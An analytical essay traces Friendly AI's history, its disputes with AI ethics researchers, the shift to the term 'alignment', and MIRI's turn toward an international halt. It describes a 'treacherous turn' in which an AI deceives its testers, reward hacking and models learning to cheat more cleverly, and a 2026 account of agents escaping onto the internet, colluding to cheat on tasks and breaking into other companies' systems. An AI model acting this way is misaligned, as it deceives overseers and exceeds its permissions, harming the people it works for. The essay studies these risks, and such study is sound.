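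The ethics of AI in use depends on people being able to overrule the machine. Broward County can switch COMPAS off, and the software will not resist. The Singularity Institute was preparing for a machine that would resist, so an audit after the first serious harm would have come too late. But a team that settles an AI's values in advance makes a decision normally left to courts and voters, and people harmed by a mistake may have nobody to appeal to. Yudkowsky proposed CEV to avoid this, although it would rely on a prediction of what people would decide instead of asking them.

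### The two fields compared

| | Friendly AI | AI ethics since about 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | A future AI that improves itself and becomes far more capable than people | Systems that courts, employers, companies and the public already use |
| Harm feared | Human extinction, or the permanent loss of nearly everything people value | Discrimination, loss of privacy, bad working conditions, power without accountability |
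| Evidence accepted | Arguments, thought experiments and mathematical proofs | Documented cases, statistical audits, and studies with the people affected |
| Remedy | Get the AI's goals right before it becomes powerful | Audits, better data, regulation, ways to challenge a decision, or not using the system |
| Who decides which values count | Programmers choose the procedure; under CEV, humanity's idealized wishes supply the values | Legislators, courts, regulators and affected groups |
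| Institutions | The Singularity Institute (later MIRI), its donors, and online forums | Universities, AIES and FAccT, newsrooms, campaign groups and regulators |

The left column describes the original program. Its questions are now part of a larger field, AI safety, in which researchers run many experiments on existing systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the ethics papers with 1,780 papers on AI safety and found some of the old contrast. The safety papers dealt with self-improving agents, wireheading and corrigibility. Studies in the ethics papers often involved affected people in the research, which those in the safety papers almost never did.

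The two fields may study the same thing for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers mostly want explanations of an AI's decisions so that people can hold someone to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

### The charge of distraction

Relations between the two fields became openly hostile after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) wrote that the tension was already several years old, but that media coverage, open letters and arguments on social media had made it much more visible. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

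Critics mainly object that speculation about extinction diverts limited attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. It may also suit technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their treatment of workers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue that such speculation makes it harder to regulate present harms. They want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions use AI, since any future AI will develop from that use.

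*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and questions each one. For example, critics hold that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have brought in the investment first, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, though they could do so without mentioning extinction.

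Defenders also answer that the stakes are higher. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. That is a good reason to investigate a risk, but a planner also has to know whether any precaution would help, as with Yudkowsky's traffic lights.

A different answer is that the two kinds of harm share causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI may worsen other existential risks. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken people's trust in public institutions, a government may find it harder to organize a response to a deadly pandemic. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to care about misinformation too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that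 concern about one AI risk usually doesn't take attention away from another.

Even when two problems share causes, funders may have to choose between them. A foundation that can pay for only one project must choose between an audit of a welfare system and a study of deceptive AI, even if each would help a little with the other problem.

### Ideology and a closed culture

Some critics object to the origins of the concern about superintelligence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people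 trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

The Singularity Institute belongs to the history they describe, since it set out to build a superintelligence for everyone's benefit. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged is equally good or bad whoever makes it. The charge is stronger against proposals that depend on value judgments, such as which people to include in CEV or what counts as having "grown up farther". When making these judgments, a small group with similar backgrounds may overlook things that outsiders would notice immediately.

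Gebru and Torres want researchers to build AI systems for defined tasks, so that engineers can develop safety protocols for them, instead of trying to build one system that does everything. Yudkowsky also thought general AI was harder to make safe, but in 2001 he wanted people who understood the danger to build it first.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety research community. They described how it recruits and persuades people through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus club, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company, and keep learning about safety from the same forums. They also described the community's funding, including grants in 2022 from the Future Fund of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, before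 his company went bankrupt. They argued that outsiders need to understand how this community combines moral conviction with claims to knowledge, because its members now advise governments.

These facts are a reason to want independent checks, but they don't show on their own that the research is bad, since other fields also have clubs, donors and favorite books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

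### Do stories about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Part of the distraction charge can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes on measures such as how likely they were and how much they would matter.

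The items about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower people's concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group of the third experiment, people thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about

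69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

would still pass the usual test by luck. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It did not appear again in the third experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But the participants answered questions soon after reading a few headlines, while the critics worry mostly about years of funding and lawmaking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill may have to leave some issues out even if voters care about all of them.

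People who want the public to act on AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when the message is about harms close to their own lives, such as job loss or damage to relationships and mental health.

### How far apart are the researchers?

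Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured whether researchers in the two fields work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled a paper "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if it contained keywords from only one field's list, and "mixed" if it contained keywords from both. They labeled each author by applying the same rule to all of that author's papers.

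Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label, safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. They concluded that the fields are deeply divided and that a few people connect them.

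However, the method exaggerates the division. It classifies authors as pure safety or pure ethics only if all their papers are purely in that field, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. Anyone who has published in both fields counts as mixed instead. Among authors with at least two papers, 2,328 of 4,564 (51%) were mixed. That is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities, though a single keyword could be enough to classify an author as mixed.

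The evidence that a few people connect the fields is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. So nearly all of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. Safety and ethics researchers probably collaborate less than they could, but these numbers don't measure how much less.

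### Where the fields now overlap

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. They thought the most striking overlap in remedies was in learning what people value. Ethics researchers develop ways to find out what different groups want from an AI, and safety researchers train models on human preferences. Both have to decide whose preferences to use.

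They also measured how similar the papers' summaries were and found that the fields are growing closer, mostly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. They cautioned that part of this similarity may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. One person sorted the papers into categories from their titles and abstracts alone, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

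Governments increasingly treat the two sets of concerns together. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which nearly a hundred experts wrote with the backing of thirty countries, discusses bias alongside loss of control. It also covers privacy, jobs and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the report largely neglects bias and fairness is therefore too harsh.

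The European Union's AI Act classifies some programs that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so a program like COMPAS could fall under it if used in Europe. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that relies on published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. AI ethicists had long wanted companies to be accountable in these ways, but neither the two laws nor the code explains how to give an AI good goals.

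### Is Friendly AI a branch of AI ethics?

Whether Friendly AI is part of AI ethics depends on how broadly we define AI ethics. If AI ethics covers every moral question that AI raises, it includes much of Friendly AI, such as the questions of whether CEV should include infants and whether a superintelligence may overrule people for their own good.

But we could just as easily put AI ethics inside AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing but note that it conflicts with how many safety researchers talk about their field.

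The engineering half of Friendly AI fits less well under ethics. Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about its successor whether its goal is human happiness or paperclips, so working on that problem requires little ethics. Friendly AI also did not come from the field that grew up around audits like ProPublica's, since Yudkowsky published his design fifteen years before that audit. Friendly AI is better described as a separate program that shares with AI ethics the unsolved question of which values a machine should serve and who gets to choose them.

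## How Friendly AI became AI alignment

Few researchers now describe their work as Friendly AI. Between 2012 and 2016, the subject got a new name, attracted academics and engineers from AI companies, and moved away from the plan of designing an AI's goals by hand. In 2012, it was still studied mostly at the Singularity Institute, which had just received its most detailed criticism from a potential funder.

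### Karnofsky's criticism

People repeatedly asked GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped direct GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the institute. He thought the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

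Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He quoted Wei Dai's comment about cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs, or in the definitions of security behind them, after decades of practice.

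He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Weaker AI tools might change the world so much beforehand that any earlier theory would be useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. Karnofsky did not multiply his two figures, but together they leave very little chance that the theory would be both relevant and successful:

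0.1 × 0.1 = 1% at most

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool, since it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, and that it would have no reason to trick anyone and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. Some people had told him that a race for power would lead someone to build an agent anyway. He answered that anyone that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too.

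Karnofsky also doubted the organization. He found few impressive endorsements and no good way for it to measure its own progress. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he knew of no achievements that supported this. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favor.

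### Yudkowsky's reply about tools

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that "show the user a plan" is an English phrase, not a program. Someone has to define what counts as a good explanation, and the machine will then search for explanations that score well. He borrowed a commenter's example in which a sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

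People may also be unable to check the advice. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. A more advanced machine might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky denied that most software only makes suggestions. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders far faster than anyone could approve them. He thought designers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little. He also thought that making a tool safe would require someone with the skills to make an agent Friendly.

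Each of them was partly right. The first popular chatbots were much like Karnofsky's tools, since they answered questions and left people to act. But companies soon gave the same kind of model access to browsers and code. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate programming tasks that take hours. Companies had a commercial reason to build agents, because approving every step takes a person's time. If a task takes 200 steps and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals alone take 100 minutes.

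Karnofsky later took the risk from AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

### Why researchers dropped "Friendly"

The institute changed its own name first, for a different reason. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with the university. MIRI (2013) also reported that researchers felt awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The announcement did not mention the word "Friendly". That October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky was still planning to write up "open problems in Friendly AI".

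*Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014) gave the reasons for dropping the term. Muehlhauser thought it might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*, and that it sounded "a bit whimsical" for serious research. He also thought a homemade name put off brilliant researchers, whom MIRI most needed to attract. A commenter who discussed AI with parts of the British government said that using the term there would undermine his arguments.

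Muehlhauser went through the alternatives and disliked "AGI safety" least. He thought "ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical, nobody would believe in "high-assurance AGI", and "AGI control" might remind people of slavery. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, answered that "safe AI" suggests a machine that is basically fine once someone adds a safety module, whereas he thought a Friendly AI needed a different design from the ground up. He added that people who like technology hear "safety" as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. He liked "Friendly AI" because it didn't sound like anything in particular.

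These were arguments about reputation and recruitment. Nobody in the discussion claimed that the theory behind the name had failed.

### Where "alignment" came from

Muehlhauser's list did not include "alignment". In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, called in a short essay for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, quoted the essay on its website. Russell compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He argued that a machine will often push anything its objective leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a company tells a delivery AI only to minimize the time for a 60-mile trip. The AI drives at 120 miles an hour instead of 60, because this cuts the trip from an hour to half an hour and its objective doesn't include pedestrians' safety.

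Drafts of MIRI's new research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Some MIRI staff remember Russell suggesting the word, but he has reportedly said that he did not coin the name and that the idea goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s. According to *[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, "AI alignment" became common in 2018, when a widely read newsletter and then the Alignment Forum adopted it.

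Russell also suggested, in an essay for the website Edge, that a robot could infer what people value from what they do. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is sometimes desirable. It learns how to help someone who wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues used the same idea in the off-switch game.

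### Bostrom's book and MIRI's agenda

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, did more than any paper to bring the argument to outsiders. He called the task of keeping a superintelligence from doing harm the "control problem". Some of his methods limit what the machine can do, and others shape its goals. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. This was a stronger reason to distrust tests than the story of the Army's tank network, which failed by accident, because Bostrom's machine would pass them deliberately.

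MIRI released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to the 2001 meaning of "Friendly". They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

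They argued that testing would not be enough. In 2002 two researchers let a program evolve an electronic circuit meant to produce a steady oscillating signal. The circuit instead used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick, and a superintelligence could find far stranger ones.

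Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted theory to come first, and used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by treating the game as a branching tree of moves and working backward from the possible endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but without this idea it is hard to explain why practical shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence still lacked an equivalent of Shannon's tree.

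One of their problems shows how hard it is to design a goal by hand. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamonds, and they define a diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. The machine then discovers a better theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects. Its goal no longer refers to anything unless it can find the old concept in its new model of the world, which would be far harder for "flourishing humans" than for diamonds.

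### Concrete problems for machine-learning researchers

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often come before theory. It did so again in AI, where neural networks were improving quickly and nobody could explain in detail why they worked. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote for people who trained such networks, and used a cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence:

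- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It covers a mess so that it can't see it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It has to tell a candy wrapper from a lost phone without asking about every object.
- It experiments with a wet mop and puts it into an electrical outlet.
- It learned to clean in an office and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

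A graduate student could study any of these problems with existing software, and a solution would be useful even if nobody built a superintelligence. Covering the mess is a small-scale form of wireheading, a term the researchers used along with "reward hacking". The researchers left out most of what Yudkowsky had cared about in 2001, such as how an AI might redesign itself and what humanity's goal should be.

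MIRI also tried to work in this style. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 MIRI talk, assumed that advanced AI would resemble more powerful versions of existing systems, and asked how to train one to carry out large, useful tasks. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) described eight research areas for this purpose, organized around two categories from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda: specifying the right goal, and limiting the damage if the goal is wrong.

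The two fields shared people as well as ideas. Christiano took part in MIRI's 2012 workshop on self-modifying agents and later co-authored *Concrete Problems*. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent human-feedback training. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive. By 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically A Book Review*, a subject that had begun with "a few weird transhumanists" had safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and researchers at several leading universities.

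### Designing a goal and training one

In the original Friendly AI research program, a designer would work out what a goal system should do, write it, and try to prove that it would keep working. If it failed, the designer could in principle find the faulty line of code. A developer of neural networks instead chooses examples and rewards, lets training set the network's parameters, and looks at how the network behaves. If it behaves badly, the developer changes the examples or rewards and trains it again.

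This second method has produced systems that people can use, which the first never did. It also provides the feedback that Karnofsky thought the institute lacked. But it gives only limited assurance. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it really failed once in every thousand uses, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The developer can therefore be about 95% sure that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. At a million uses a day, a failure rate just below that would still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

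Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Christiano argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. A proof would not have this weakness, but nobody knows how to state the property it should establish for a large network.

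### Aligned but not Friendly

The meaning of "alignment" slowly changed. Suppose a dictator tells an AI to search phone records and list the organizers of a peaceful protest so his police can arrest them. The AI understands him, tells him the truth, stops whenever he asks, and produces an accurate list.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) called an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, an AI that tries to help a dictator imprison innocent people because he wants it to is aligned with him. It is not Friendly, because Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by its benefit to human beings. An AI that secretly left names off the dictator's list of people to imprison would do less harm, but it would not be aligned with him.

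Christiano's definition, now called "intent alignment", depends on what the AI is trying to do, not on whether it succeeds. An aligned AI may buy its owner apples because it wrongly believes he prefers them to oranges. To decide whether to ask him, it should consider how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be. Yudkowsky's AI made much the same judgment when it waited ten seconds before transforming the Midwest.

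Christiano had good reason to define the problem narrowly. If developers can't get an AI to try to do what a person wants, they can't get it to do good either, and researchers can work on this without first settling moral philosophy. But success may help whoever controls the AI, including a dictator. Someone else then has to decide who may give it orders and which orders are forbidden.

MIRI's usage narrowed too. In 2014 its researchers wrote of alignment with "human interests", but by July 2016 its machine-learning agenda used "aligned" to mean aligned with the interests of the operators. *Don't call it AI alignment* points out that the term conflicts with both Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing it with "aimability", for getting an AI to do what someone intends, "good or bad", and "goalcraft",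 for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Most technical work on alignment is about aimability, whereas Friendly AI always required both.

### Influence and resemblance

Many early ideas have later counterparts, some of which may have been developed independently. The table marks influence as documented only where the later work names the earlier one or the same people produced both.

| Early idea | Later counterpart | Influence |
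|---|---|---|
| A goal that survives self-modification (2001) | Tiling agents (2013) | Documented: Yudkowsky worked on both |
| Goals that people can correct (2001) | Corrigibility (2015) | Documented: Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2015 paper |
| CEV (2004) | Bostrom's "indirect normativity" (2014) | Documented: Bostrom discusses CEV at length |
| MIRI's categories of goal specification and error tolerance (2014) | Eight areas of machine-learning research (2016) | Documented: Taylor and colleagues name their source |
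| An AI that doubts its stated goals (2001) | The off-switch game (2016) | Resemblance |
| Learning what is Friendly from programmers' answers (2001) | Human-feedback training (2017) | Resemblance |
| "Wisdom tournaments", or practice on imaginary failures (2001) | Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior | Resemblance |
| "Shapers", the reasons behind moral judgments (2001) | Anthropic's constitution, which explains its reasons (2026) | Resemblance |

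Most of the documented links between Friendly AI and AI alignment involve MIRI's own staff and Bostrom. The methods that companies use to train and test their models only resemble the early ideas. Engineers had practical reasons to ask people which answers they preferred, and could have thought of doing so without knowing the work from 2001. The early program influenced the companies most clearly by persuading some of their founders and researchers that the problem mattered.

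### MIRI gives up on its research

As the field grew, MIRI became less hopeful about its contribution. In 2017 it began a new line of research that it kept mostly secret. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon (2020) wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was hopeful enough about it to make it MIRI's main work. They didn't think anyone else's plan was good enough either.

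In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data center that broke the ban, even by airstrike. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) ranked policy first among MIRI's priorities, public communication second and technical research third. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its team working on the mathematical foundations of agents left that year.

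Bensinger and colleagues (2025) set out the argument behind the new policy in *The Problem*. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, and that those goals will probably be wrong. They expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they think governments can still prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response. MIRI keeps a version of the text on its website as the fuller account of its position.

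### From a minus sign to a treaty

In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended nearly the opposite. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up AI research altogether). He put a plus sign beside selective support, in which people back the projects that take Friendliness seriously.

His reasons were the same ones he gave for not delaying a Friendly AI. He argued that growing computing power would favor careless builders, that nanotechnology might arrive first, and that Friendliness seemed to need so little extra work that a careful project could still finish first.

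In his 2008 chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He thought a plan that needs everyone was unworkable, and that a plan that needs a majority might work if there were decades to prepare. He preferred one that a single group could carry out alone. MIRI now recommends something close to the plan that needs everyone, except that powerful states would force the unwilling to comply.

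In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined a small team writing a clever program that no inspector could easily find. The leading models are now trained in huge data centers on specialized chips that only a few companies can make, so governments have something to inspect. His estimate of the extra work also looks far too low, since MIRI spent about two decades on the problem and did not solve it.

But his argument about computing power still causes trouble for a ban. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. It will need only eight chips after about

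log₂ (100,000 / 8) ≈ 14 years

A treaty would therefore have to keep tightening its limits or stop people from finding better methods. MIRI's leaders accept this, and some of them hope to use the time to raise human intelligence so that a later generation can solve the problem.

### The book of 2025 and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow modern AI instead of designing it, so nobody chooses what it ends up wanting. They compare training with evolution, which favored ancestors who liked sugar because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. An AI might similarly come to want something that only coincided with good behavior in training, and then remake the world to get more of it.

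The book proposes a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It also proposes a ban on research into more efficient AI methods.

In an online review, the philosopher William MacAskill agreed that an AI takeover is a serious risk but found the case for near-certainty weak. He argued that developers can look ahead in a way evolution could not, by testing a model in unusual situations and changing its training if they dislike the results. He also thought the book moves too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to an AI that kills everyone, because a cautious AI might accept a good deal from humans rather than risk a war it could lose.

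In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability that the book hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study each generation and apply most of what they learn to the next. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and the methods have to work on that one on the first try. That is true, but the problem is much easier if the previous model was almost as capable than if it was far weaker, and nobody knows how large the difference will be.

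In his *New Scientist* review, *No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says*, Jacob Aron (2025) regarded the scenario as science fiction and wanted people to focus on the problems they already have.

### MIRI's position in late 2026

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it with the year's events. They described agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet, coordinated in large groups to cheat on their tasks, and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. They noted that the public learned only in August how serious this was.

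These events give reason to doubt that AI systems will remain passive tools and that companies can contain what they build. They don't settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Christiano thinks the attack on the company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome. People also managed to stop the agents.

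Christiano has long expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, and he still thinks disaster is less likely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He now thinks developers should probably slow down until they have the security and oversight to stop later if they need to. Yudkowsky also wants AI development to slow down, though he marked this as a negative in 2001.

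MIRI wants to go further. In October 2026 its president, Soares, called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He would let researchers continue with specialized systems, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Gebru and Torres recommend something similar, for quite different reasons. Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%, but said he did not think it was inevitable.
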